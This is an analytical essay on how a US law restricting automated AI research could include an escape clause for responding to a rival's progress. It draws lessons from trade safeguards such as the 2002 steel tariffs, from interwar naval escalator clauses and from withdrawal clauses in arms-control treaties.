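An independent panel could correct some of these mistakes. It could trace each report to its origin to check that the sources are independent, and separate analysts' observations from their projections. It could also publish how often earlier findings proved right. A finding about secret research would probably depend on classified material, like that in the annex to the House committee's report, so the panel's members would need security clearances. They would also need technical knowledge, and many of the people who have it work for companies that would benefit if the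 restrictions were lifted. The panel could take evidence from those companies without giving them a vote.

Outside reviewers can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet strategic forces. The panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. Choosing reviewers with differing views of the rival would reduce that risk. Even a well-chosen panel can only assess the evidence intelligence agencies have collected, and before Pasechnik defected the agencies had very little evidence of what Biopreparat was doing.

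## Trade safeguards as a model for proof and payment

An independent panel can check the evidence about a rival, but a statute must also specify what happens if the panel is unconvinced and whether the government owes compensation for using the clause. Trade law has had rules on both questions for decades. A safeguard measure is a temporary trade barrier that a country may impose when a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries, even if the exporters did not cheat. It lets the country suspend a promise of low tariffs that has proved more harmful than expected.

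METI's *Safeguards*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry, traces trade safeguards to a 1943 treaty between the United States and Mexico. In 1947, negotiators included them in Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which still governs trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* added detailed procedures in 1995. The United States applies safeguards under section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, codified in the United States Code under *Positive Adjustment by Industries Injured by Imports* (2022).

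### From petition to tariff

An American case can start with a petition from a trade association, company, union or group of workers that represents an industry. The president, the US Trade Representative or either of two congressional committees can also request an investigation. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) then holds public hearings, where importers and consumers can answer the industry's evidence. The commission has six members with fixed terms, and no party may hold more than three seats.

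The commissioners decide whether imports have increased so much that they are a "substantial cause" of serious injury, meaning a cause that is important and no less important than any other. Serious injury is a "significant overall impairment" in the industry's position. To judge it, they look at idle factories, unemployment and firms that cannot earn a reasonable profit. A clearly imminent threat of serious injury also counts, but the WTO agreement requires officials to show it with facts, not "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". If a recession is hurting the industry at the same time, they may not blame that harm on imports.

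| Step under section 201 | Ordinary case | Case alleging critical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| USITC decides on injury | 120 days from the request, or 150 if unusually complicated | 180 days, or 210 |
| USITC reports and recommends a remedy | 180 days from the request | 240 days |
| President decides | 60 days after the report | 50 days after the report if provisional relief is in force |
| Provisional relief | Only for perishable farm goods and citrus | USITC has 60 days and the president 30; relief lasts up to 200 days |

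The president cannot impose a safeguard if the commission finds no injury. If the commission finds injury and recommends a remedy, the president must judge whether the economic and social benefits of acting would exceed the costs. The president may choose a different remedy or none, but must give Congress detailed reasons for doing so. Congress then has 90 days to put the commission's recommendation into effect by joint resolution, which the president could veto.

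The statute also limits the size and length of the relief. A tariff can rise by at most 50 percentage points, and only as far as the injury requires. Relief can last up to four years, or eight in total with an extension, which requires evidence that the industry is adjusting to competition. Any measure longer than a year must be loosened at regular intervals. After a measure ends, the same product is normally exempt from new safeguards for as long as that measure lasted, with a minimum of two years.

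A country that uses a safeguard must also try to compensate the exporting countries it affects, for example by lowering tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may retaliate by suspending "substantially equivalent" concessions. However, if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules, they must wait three years to retaliate, so a government that proves its case can use the clause for that long without compensating them.

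### The 2002 steel tariffs

The steel case began in June 2001 with a request from the US Trade Representative. Grossman and Sykes report in *United States – Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* that the USITC divided the products among 27 industries. It found injury in eight, found none in 15, and split three to three on the other four. The law lets the president treat either side of a tie as the commission's decision. President George W. Bush accepted the finding of injury for tin mill products and stainless steel wire, and the finding of no injury for tool steel and stainless fittings.

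On 5 March 2002, President George W. Bush announced tariffs that would fall each year, as the Federal Register's *Action Under Section 203 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2002) records.

| Product | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most flat steel, hot-rolled and cold-finished bar, tin mill products | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| Rebar, welded tubes, stainless bar and rod | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Carbon and alloy fittings | 13% | 10% | 7% |
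| Stainless wire | 8% | 7% | 6% |

The 30% tariff applied to steel slabs only above a quota of 4.9 million tonnes. Bush exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, along with developing countries that supplied only small amounts. The tariffs took effect on 20 March for three years and one day. The extra day made a mid-term review mandatory, since the statute requires one only for measures longer than three years.

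The European Union asked for consultations within two days of the announcement, according to the USTR's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, and then prepared to retaliate. International Law Group's *Economic Sanctions* describes a regulation with duties of 8% to 100% on American goods. The duties would raise €626 million, in response to tariffs on at least €2.4 billion a year of European exports. SteelOrbis' *EU establishing retaliatory tariffs on US goods* explains that the full duties would start on 20 March 2005, after the three-year wait, or immediately if the WTO ruled against the United States.

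A WTO panel ruled against all ten American measures in 2003, and on 10 November the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, upheld most of its reasoning. The WTO's summary of *US – Steel Safeguards* lists three main faults:

- The USITC had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments led to the rise in imports of each product.
- Imports of some products had been falling towards the end of the period it studied.
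- The commission had counted imports from countries that Bush later exempted, and had not properly shown that the remaining imports caused the injury by themselves.

Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, more than 15 months early and six days before the WTO formally adopted the ruling. Bush (2003), in *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards*, said the tariffs had "achieved their purpose" and did not mention the WTO or Europe. Following the mid-term review, *Proclamation 7741* cites changed economic circumstances as a legal ground for ending the tariffs. VOA's *US Lifts Steel Tariffs* (2003) reported that the United States would have faced more than $2 billion in European sanctions later that month if the tariffs had stayed, a figure that probably counts the trade affected rather than the duties. Manufacturers that used steel had also complained about prices, but the threat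 of retaliation explains the date better than a gradual recovery in the steel industry.

In this case the rules on proof and payment worked together, because the ruling that the proof was inadequate ended Europe's obligation to wait. But the tariffs had been in force for almost 20 months by the time the Appellate Body ruled, about three times the usual estimate of the American lead in AI. If companies resumed automated AI research because of a faulty finding, a review that slow would come too late to matter.

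### What counts as a cause

Grossman and Sykes think the failure lay partly in the law itself. They argue that "increased imports" cannot cause an injury, because the quantity of imports is a result of supply and demand. If American steelmakers' costs rise, for example, they produce less and buyers import more steel. The higher costs cause both the industry's decline and the rise in imports. One remedy they discuss is to ask whether supply conditions abroad have changed. They conclude that any government that uses a safeguard will almost certainly lose if another country challenges it.

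A shrinking AI lead can also have several causes. Chinese researchers may have made discoveries, someone may have stolen an American model, or the restriction may have slowed American labs as Congress intended. A government worried about national security may care about the loss whatever its cause, but the cause should affect the response. The obvious answer to theft is better security, which doesn't require anyone to resume dangerous research. A clause could therefore require the fact-finder to name the main causes and say whether a narrower remedy would address them.

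A drafter could also adapt Article XIX's requirement that safeguards address only injury resulting from "unforeseen developments". Governments largely ignored those words in later decades, because nobody could say what negotiators had foreseen in 1947, until the Appellate Body revived them in 1999. Congress could avoid that confusion in an AI statute by publishing a forecast of China's progress. It already expects China to continue frontier development, so progress at the expected pace would not justify lifting the restriction, but progress well beyond the forecast might. This would keep the clause from ending the restriction on its first day, although supporters who wanted to match China from the start would object to accepting a foreseeable loss.

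### Why using the clause should cost something

Economists have argued that an escape clause can strengthen an agreement by allowing temporary exceptions. In *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990), Bagwell and Staiger model governments that cooperate because future trade is worth more to them than a one-time gain from cheating. When trade surges, that gain grows, and a rigid agreement may collapse. Allowing some temporary protection makes cheating less tempting. Grossman and Sykes add an argument Sykes made in 1991, that governments may promise more if they know they can suspend a promise that becomes politically unbearable.

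*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why using an escape clause should carry a penalty. Governments know more than their partners about the political pressure they face at home, and any of them can claim an emergency. If there is a penalty, a government will use the clause only when the pressure is severe.

A hypothetical government gains 5 by breaking its promise in an ordinary year and 30 in a year of severe pressure, but loses 25 in cooperation if it abandons the agreement. Without an escape clause, it keeps its promise in ordinary years and leaves in the first severe one, because 30 exceeds 25. If it can use a clause without payment, it suspends the promise every year. If the clause requires a payment of 10, the government uses it only in severe years, when it nets 20 and the agreement survives. If the payment is 28, the government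 leaves in a severe year, because it would net 5 by leaving and only 2 by using the clause. Drafters who want the clause used only in severe years, and the agreement to survive them, therefore need a payment between 5 and 25.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested part of this theory in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* They studied antidumping laws, which let a country put extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. A government needs such a law at home before it can use this exception to WTO rules, so having one is a measure of flexibility. A government that plans to join the WTO may pass an antidumping law for that reason, so Kucik and Reinhardt used statistical models that allow for influence in both directions. In these models, countries with antidumping laws were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged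 lower tariffs in practice.

This is good evidence that an available exit makes commitments easier to accept, and it fits the argument that an escape clause could help an AI restriction pass. It is much weaker evidence on how demanding the terms of exit should be. A country that imposes antidumping duties owes exporters no compensation, and the USITC needs to find only "material" injury, a lower standard than the "serious" injury required for a safeguard. Officials must still investigate and prove dumping, but the terms are less demanding than those for a safeguard. The case for making governments give something up when they use an exit rests mostly on theory and on episodes such as the steel tariffs.

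### The national security exception

GATT also has a security exception, with far fewer conditions. Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The state doesn't have to hold hearings, prove an injury or compensate anyone. For decades the United States and some other governments maintained that each state alone judges whether the exception applies.

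In April 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether it could review a state's use of Article XXI, the security exception. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian road and rail shipments to Central Asia from crossing its territory. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision, and the United States supported that view of the law. The panel disagreed, holding that judges can decide objectively whether an emergency exists, while the state decides what its security requires, provided that it acts in good faith and its measures bear a plausible relation to the emergency. The panel still ruled in Russia's favor because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in an emergency since 2014.

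That division would suit an AI clause. A court or commission could decide whether the rival had carried out the research named in the statute, and the president could decide whether national security required lifting the restrictions. If the clause instead followed Article XXI and applied "considers" to both questions, a reviewer would have almost nothing to check.

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the US president restrict imports that threaten national security.

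| | Section 201 | Section 232 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | USITC, an independent commission | Commerce Department |
| Test | Serious injury from increased imports | Threat to impair national security |
| Time to report | 180 days in an ordinary case | 270 days |
| Time for the president to decide | 60 days | 90 days |
| Largest tariff increase | 50 percentage points | No stated limit |
| Longest duration | Four years, or eight with an extension | No stated limit |
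| Payment to exporters | Compensation or retaliation | None, in the American view |

Section 232 is attractive because its test is looser and because the Commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, makes the finding. Officials must consider how foreign competition affects the welfare of individual industries, so ordinary economic harm counts as a national security concern. The formal timeline is no faster.

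In March 2018 President Trump used section 232 to put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal. The EU treated the tariffs as a safeguard, although the United States had not called them one, and responded with duties of its own. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex based the first stage of those duties on €2.83 billion of European steel exports. In its *U.S. Oral Closing Statement* (2021), the USTR disputed the argument that tariffs could be a safeguard regardless of what the United States had intended.

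In December 2022 WTO panels rejected the American security defence, finding no emergency in international relations of the kind Article XXI requires. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington had blocked appointments. The rulings therefore had no binding effect.

### Whether an easy exception displaces a demanding one

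The steel industry got tariff relief by different legal routes in 2002 and 2018. The 2002 safeguard ended in less than 21 months. The 2018 tariffs stayed in force, with quotas and exemptions for some allies, and in 2025 Trump raised them to 50% for most countries. Other circumstances also differed, including the president's views on trade and the collapse of the WTO's appeals system, so the legal route does not fully explain why the 2018 tariffs lasted longer.

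Governments had looked for alternatives easier than safeguards before the 1995 agreement. The WTO notes that they seldom used Article XIX and that some preferred "grey area" deals, in which an exporting country agreed to limit its own sales of cars, steel or semiconductors. The 1995 agreement banned these deals. After the 2002 steel case, the United States imposed no new safeguard under section 201 until 2018, when Trump approved tariffs on solar panels and washing machines. American companies relied heavily on antidumping cases during that period. President Obama imposed safeguard tariffs on Chinese tyres in 2009 under section 421, a separate provision that applied only to China.

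This evidence is consistent with governments choosing the route that requires the least proof and payment, and Grossman and Sykes had warned that governments unable to use safeguards might return to something worse. But it doesn't prove that an easy exception displaces a demanding one, because the demand for protection changes over time and Trump used both laws within three months in 2018.

A general waiver would probably be the easiest way to lift an AI restriction. If the statute let the president suspend it "in the interest of national security", no administration would bother to prove a rival's conduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careful drafter would leave out such a waiver and state that the escape clause is the only way to lift the restriction in response to foreign development. Any exemption for military or classified research would also need limits, or companies could move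 prohibited work into government contracts. The clause's standard of proof must also be possible to meet. Otherwise, a president facing real evidence of a Chinese advance would press Congress for repeal or stop enforcing the law.

### A safeguard procedure for AI

An AI version of the USITC would need members from both parties, fixed terms, and clearance to read intelligence. It should not accept petitions from AI companies as freely as the USITC accepts them from steelmakers, because AI companies would have reason to file constantly. Congress could let only the president and the intelligence committees request investigations, and adopt the trade rule that normally bars a second investigation of the same subject within a year. Because AI changes a lot in a year, the commission would need to use the rule's good-cause exception when important new evidence arrived. Public hearings would have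 to leave out secret sources. The USITC already lets authorised representatives see confidential business information under a protective order, and an AI commission could let cleared lawyers challenge classified evidence on behalf of those who want to keep the restriction.

Congress would have to write a new definition of injury, because under the trade definition, lost sales to Chinese competitors could justify allowing dangerous research. It could better serve the clause's purpose by defining injury as a significant overall impairment of the country's ability to deter or withstand an attack. The statute could then list what the commission must examine, such as whether a rival's models can find flaws in American networks faster than defenders can repair them. As in trade law, a threatened injury would have to be clearly imminent, and the rival's prohibited research would have to be at least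 as important a cause of the injury as any other.

The WTO's objection to the exempted steel imports also suggests that a release should cover only what the evidence covers. If the commission relied on China's progress in AI generally, its finding would not justify lifting restrictions on automated research in particular.

Section 201 offers a compromise between the "shall" and "may" versions of the clause. If the commission made a negative finding, the president could not lift the restriction. After a positive finding, the president could still refuse to lift it if the added danger outweighed the lost lead, though that would weaken deterrence somewhat. If the commission tied, the restriction should stay in place. Letting the president break the tie, as in the steel case, would leave the finding to the official the commission is supposed to check.

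The ordinary timetable is too slow. The commission's 180 days, the president's 60 and another 15 for the tariffs to take effect add up to 255 days. That is more than eight months, while common estimates of the American lead in AI are six or seven months. The route for critical circumstances fits better because it takes about 90 days. It requires "clear evidence" and a risk that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair.

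Some of the limits on duration carry over well. Permission to resume research could shrink on a fixed schedule, so that companies and officials had to justify keeping it. Just as a protected industry must show that it is adjusting, the government could have to show what it did with the time, such as securing model weights or seeking an agreement with the rival. The bar on repeated use does not carry over, because it would keep the United States restrained for at least two years after most releases, even if the rival had openly resumed.

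The hardest part to translate is the payment. A rival that made no promise has no claim to compensation. The people who bear the cost of a release are the public at home and other countries exposed to an accident, so a payment should go to them if possible. Congress could choose among several forms:

- Companies that resume the research could pay for outside verifiers and better security. This is easy to administer, but the fee would probably be small next to what the companies expected to gain.
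- A release could automatically suspend a benefit that the wider industry values, such as faster permits for data centres. European retaliation worked in a similar way, by threatening American exporters who had nothing to do with steel and so giving them a reason to oppose the tariffs.
- The government could tighten other safety rules to offset the added danger, for example by capping the computing power for the released research and putting resident inspectors in every lab that does it.

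The third form of compensation comes closest to the "substantially equivalent" concessions of trade law, because it reduces the danger for the people who face it. It would be the most contested, since nobody can measure two AI risks precisely enough to show that they cancel out. If any of these forms of compensation were politically harder than repealing the restriction, a government would choose repeal.

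### Where the analogy fails

If a government imposes provisional duties and the investigation then finds no injury, the WTO agreement requires a prompt refund. Automated AI research cannot be reversed this way. If officials lift restrictions by mistake, a company can delete a model it built in the meantime, but its researchers will remember how they built it, and copies may already exist elsewhere. Early relief should therefore cover only steps that officials can undo, such as reserving chips or reviewing licence applications.

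A rival's decisive lead might be as permanent as the damage from release, which is the best argument for acting quickly. Under the trade test for critical circumstances, only lasting damage from delay matters. An AI commission would also have to consider lasting damage from release, and it would have poorer evidence than the USITC, which can use customs records to measure steel imports.

Safeguards also belong to an agreement in which every member has made promises. An exporter can claim compensation because the importing country has promised it low tariffs, and it can retaliate by withdrawing concessions of its own. The WTO limits that retaliation to an equivalent amount and has usually provided judges to settle disputes. A country that restricts AI alone has no reciprocal promise from its rival, which can accelerate by any amount, for any reason, without a tribunal to order it to stop.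 Any penalty for using an AI escape clause would have to come entirely from domestic law, which the same government could later change. If Washington and Beijing promised each other even modest limits, each could respond to a breach by withdrawing its own, and the WTO's rules on equivalent retaliation would be much easier to copy.

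## Naval treaty clauses that raised limits in step with a rival

A restriction on AI could loosen by degrees, much as trade rules limit retaliation to an equivalent amount. A finding that a rival has continued development would raise the limit only as far as the rival's conduct requires, and everything above the new limit would stay illegal. Naval powers tried this between the world wars with what they called escalator clauses.

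The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and capped how many the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could keep. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted further limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not, so the other three each wanted a way to respond if a country outside those limits built too many ships.

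### What the clauses allowed

Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, allowed any of the three parties to exceed its limits if its security was "in the opinion of that Party materially affected by new construction" by any other power. It had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed in each category of ship, and why. It did not need their consent, but they could then make "a proportionate increase in the category or categories specified". The standard of proof was therefore very low, but the exemption covered only the specified categories, so a threat from foreign destroyers did not free a navy to build whatever it liked.

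After Japan walked out of the next round of talks, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936. It dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. Several clauses in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* could loosen those limits.

| Clause | Trigger | Wait | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New construction by an outside power | None | The increase the invoking party named, with proportionate increases for the others |
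| 1936, Article 4 | Any Washington treaty power fails to accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | None | 16-inch guns for everyone |
| 1936, Article 6 | Any power's cruiser building | None after notice, though each new ship needed four months' warning | Cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, instead of 8,000 |
| 1936, Article 25 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Three months | As far as each party considered necessary, subject to any agreement |

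Article 25 required the most explanation, since a party had to state "precisely the nature and extent" of its departure and its reasons. The parties then had to consult to keep departures to a minimum. For any other change of circumstances, Article 26 let a party alter its building programme for the year, but not exceed the limits on ship size and guns. A party could not cite construction that the treaty allowed another party as such a change.

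### Destroyers and submarines in 1936

Britain was the first to use Article 21. In February, Norman Davis reported that Britain planned to keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). Britain sent formal notes to Washington and Tokyo on 15 July, according to *Naval Strength*, a newspaper report of that month. The United States answered that it would "very reluctantly" do the same (*Competitive Naval Policies*, The New Zealand Herald, 1936).

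Japan's response was harder to fit into the treaty. Britain's 26.7% increase would have entitled Japan to exceed its own destroyer limit of 105,500 tons by about 28,000 tons, but Japan did not have that many old destroyers to keep. It proposed to keep 11,059 tons of old destroyers and make up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of old submarines, which would have put it almost 30% above its submarine limit of 52,700 tons.

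Submarine tonnage was not equal in value to destroyer tonnage. Poverty Bay Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1936) noted that Britain had only 44,769 tons of under-age submarines and the United States 32,260, so neither had a surplus of modern boats to set against Japan's. The United States objected that a matching increase had to stay in the same category, but Britain was less worried about the practical effect. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* relayed a Foreign Office view that the old submarines were not very alarming.

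In December Japan agreed to invoke Article 21 separately for submarines. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American reply that Japan was entitled to be "the sole judge" of its security needs, provided it used the article. Japan had cited "the present international situation", although the article required new construction by an outside power. Britain did much the same that month when it kept five old cruisers, which Sir Samuel Hoare, the navy minister, justified by "the deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard, 1936). The parties insisted on the procedure but had stopped asking whether the article's condition had been met.

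The cruiser release was small. According to *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers*, Britain promised to keep the ships for no more than five years of peacetime service and to convert them for anti-aircraft use. In response, Saito announced in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan would keep one old cruiser of 3,120 tons. This was a weak test of the clause, because the three navies were arguing about whether to scrap old ships that they could soon have kept anyway. The tonnage limits applied to the fleets as they stood on 31 December 1936, and the treaty's limits expired the same day.

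### The cost of committing to 14-inch guns

The clause on battleship guns worked automatically, without any official having to determine that Japan was building anything. The 14-inch limit required the agreement of all five Washington powers by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit went back to 16 inches. This resembles the AI trigger that is met when a rival has no similar restriction, except that the naval clause restored the previous limit instead of removing limits altogether.

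Britain could not wait for the gun limit deadline before starting its new battleships. The 1930 treaty barred new battleships until the end of 1936, and Hoare announced on 29 July 1936 that Britain had ordered two. It laid both keels on 1 January 1937, three months before the deadline. These were the first ships of the King George V class, designed for 14-inch guns. Changing to larger guns would have required new turrets and caused a long delay while Germany and Italy were building.

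The British order also released money in the United States. Congress had appropriated initial funds for two battleships on condition that the president determine "as a fact" that another signatory of the 1930 treaty had begun building replacements. This condition was close to a domestic escape clause, and its trigger was easy to check because Hoare had announced the order himself.

The Americans started later and designed their ships to allow a change of guns. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, a 1937 telegram, says that construction had begun on the two ships but that the government still had to choose their guns. The government asked the other naval powers one last time to accept 14 inches. Japan refused, and the United States chose 16. Its designers had planned the North Carolina class around twelve 14-inch guns in three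 turrets, but had made sure that three-gun 16-inch turrets would fit in the same places.

| | King George V | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| First keel laid | January 1937 | October 1937 |
| First ship in service | December 1940 | April 1941 |
| Main guns | Ten 14-inch | Nine 16-inch |
| Weight of one armour-piercing shell | 1,590 lb | 2,700 lb |
| Weight of a full broadside | 15,900 lb | 24,300 lb |

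Both ships were designed to 35,000 tons, but the American ship could fire about 53% more weight in one broadside, partly because the US Navy developed an unusually heavy shell for its new guns. The late change also left the American ship with armour designed to stop 14-inch shells, because the designers did not have the weight to improve it. Britain got a modern battleship four months sooner, when it was already at war.

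Raising a limit late therefore helps whoever has not yet committed resources. An AI company that had bought chips and planned a training run around one ceiling might gain little if the ceiling rose halfway through the run, while a competitor that had waited could use the full increase. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting review dates before companies make large commitments. It could also let companies prepare for the next ceiling without using it, as the American designers did.

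### A higher tonnage limit on weak evidence

By early 1938 Washington and London suspected that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons, which Japan would neither confirm nor deny. On 8 March, Cordell Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any outside power had authorised or built such a ship. He saw this as a serious objection to using Article 25. But he also thought Japan's refusal to provide information in itself affected American security, and he wanted no upper limit on the size or guns of American battleships.

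The two governments gave notice about three weeks later. Their letters cited the lack of assurances from Japan, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938). Britain asked only for more tonnage, while the United States also reserved the right to exceed 16-inch guns. The notice started a three-month wait. *Naval Expansion* reported that The Times of London called this a "breathing space" that might make the step unnecessary, but Japan gave no assurances during it. On 30 June the three parties signed a protocol permitting larger ships, listed in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*. Navy General Board, a naval history site, puts the new limit at 45,000 tons and stresses that the treaty did not make this increase automatic.

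The suspicion was correct. In November 1937, Japan had secretly laid the keel of the Yamato, a battleship with 18.1-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. The parties had raised their limit on poor evidence, and because they did not know the ship's true size, the new limit was far too low to match it.

France said instead that it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit, according to *Navy Strength*, a report from April 1938. Germany was already exceeding it with the Bismarck, which it had been building since 1936 and declared at 35,000 tons, though the ship's true figure was over 41,000. According to the same report, Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships in reply. Japan already had such ships under construction, so the American decision was only a pretext, but Japan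 had it because the release from the limits was announced.

### Whether the clauses preserved any restraint

Historians disagree about what the naval treaties achieved. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, concludes that the treaty system failed to halt naval rivalry, and that its breakdown exposed the weakness of limits that left out some countries and technologies. Limits on big-gun ships had encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers and submarines, and American carrier aircraft eventually sank the battleship Yamato. But Hall credits the system with letting Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, judges the treaties "generally successful" in promoting American security, but finds that the more fundamental the tensions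 between countries, the less likely disarmament is to succeed.

The 1938 protocol is the best evidence that the escalator clauses had an effect. Hull had wanted no ceiling, but after three months of consultation the United States accepted one. The ceiling lasted until September 1939, when Britain went to war with Germany and used a separate wartime article to suspend all its treaty obligations. Without Article 25, the United States would probably have had to choose between staying at 35,000 tons and leaving the treaty.

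The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Britain, France and the United States were hardly preparing to fight each other by then, and keeping friendly navies under a common limit was not the hard part. The clauses had no visible effect on Japan, the country that mattered most. Japan is also the closer comparison for a domestic AI law, because it was outside the treaty, as the rival would be outside the law. Proportional release can preserve part of a domestic restriction after the rival has gone ahead, but the naval record gives little reason to expect that it would also hold the rival back.

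### A ceiling on training compute

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI system and raises the cap in steps. These steps mostly depend on whether development has become safe, so they are not escape clauses. But a similar cap could rise to match a rival's training runs. Suppose a US law limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and officials verify that a Chinese company has completed a run of 3 × 10²⁶. The cap for American companies would then rise to 3 × 10²⁶ and no further. As under Article 21, the increase would apply only to the category concerned.

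The main difficulty is measuring the rival's training compute. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard, and the 1936 treaty required parties to report each ship's displacement, dimensions and guns at least four months before laying the keel. Japan still hid the Yamato's size once it had stopped reporting. A training run leaves no comparable object behind, so officials would probably have only a range, for example 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ operations. If they matched the low end and the true figure was the high end, American companies would be limited to a third of the rival's compute. The opposite mistake would allow them three times the rival's compute.

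Overestimates can also compound. If the rival followed a similar rule and each government overestimated the other's latest run by 25%, two increases by each side would raise the level from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 7.3 × 10²⁶, even though neither had tried to get ahead.

Even an exact count could mislead because, as Finke points out, better algorithms and data would keep improving AI under a fixed cap. If Chinese researchers needed half as much compute to reach the same capability, an equal cap would leave American companies well behind. Tonnage had the same flaw, as the two battleship classes showed, but a naval architect could at least estimate a ship's fighting power from its guns and armour.

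States also have less time to respond with AI than they had with battleships. Article 25's three months were about 6% of the time it took to build the King George V. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving his agreement, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. The same wait would use up more than half of an American lead of six or seven months.

A ceiling on the share of research done by AI systems would be harder still to match, because there is no agreed unit. A laboratory where AI wrote 80% of the code but chose 10% of the experiments could defend reporting either figure, and outsiders would need its internal records to check. A share also doesn't measure scale, so a small company that had automated everything could pose less of a threat than a large one that had automated a third.

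Compute is therefore the better candidate, preferably with a ceiling that rises in a few fixed steps instead of tracking every estimate. The law could set steps at 1, 3 and 10 × 10²⁶ operations and raise the ceiling only to the highest step that the low end of the official estimate had passed. An estimate of 2 to 6 × 10²⁶ would leave the ceiling at 1 × 10²⁶, and one of 4 to 8 × 10²⁶ would raise it to 3 × 10²⁶. This would stop small errors from raising the limit, but American companies would usually be allowed less compute than the rival was using. A legislator who worried more about losing the lead than about an accident would have reason to reject this design.

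## Withdrawal clauses in arms-control treaties

A naval power that used an escalator clause stayed in the treaty under a higher limit. Most arms-control treaties since the 1960s instead make a party choose between keeping every obligation and leaving. Their withdrawal clauses let a party leave after notice, usually for stated reasons. A drafter could copy the wording into an AI statute almost unchanged, and governments have used these clauses often enough to show that they do little to restrain them.

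### The standard clause

The withdrawal wording dates from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised the "supreme interests" of its country. Under the treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests except underground. The Americans worried about China, which was building a bomb and would not join. An American and British draft from 1962 would have let a party leave if nuclear explosions by a country outside the treaty endangered its security, which was effectively an escape clause. The Soviet Union objected to a withdrawal clause, and the negotiators settled on the vaguer language.

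China tested its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, and France kept testing there until 1974, but none of the three founding parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty withdrew. China and France, which had not joined the treaty, were far behind the founders in nuclear weapons, so the founders could wait with little risk.

Later treaties kept the phrase and added conditions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a withdrawing state must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and describe the events it has in mind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required six months' notice. The longest notice period among the nuclear treaties Finke surveys is twelve months, in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed.

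Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, reviewed official guides to treaty drafting and found that the overwhelming majority of exit clauses require no justification. Arms-control treaties are the main exception, but Helfer quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes, who pointed out in 1972 that the withdrawing party alone decides whether the events it cites are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether they have jeopardised its supreme interests. The other parties can dispute its reasons, but they cannot refuse the withdrawal because they find those reasons weak.

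Notice requirements therefore constrain withdrawal more than requirements to give reasons. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that a state that has given notice must keep all its obligations until the notice period ends, so it cannot lawfully build a forbidden weapon as soon as it announces its withdrawal. The state remains responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves, and it can revoke its notice before the withdrawal takes effect.

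### When a treaty has no exit clause

If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a state must give twelve months' notice. According to Helfer, the lawyers who prepared the convention disagreed about which treaties a state could leave. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed a list of treaties that would continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The final text leaves the question to be argued case by case.

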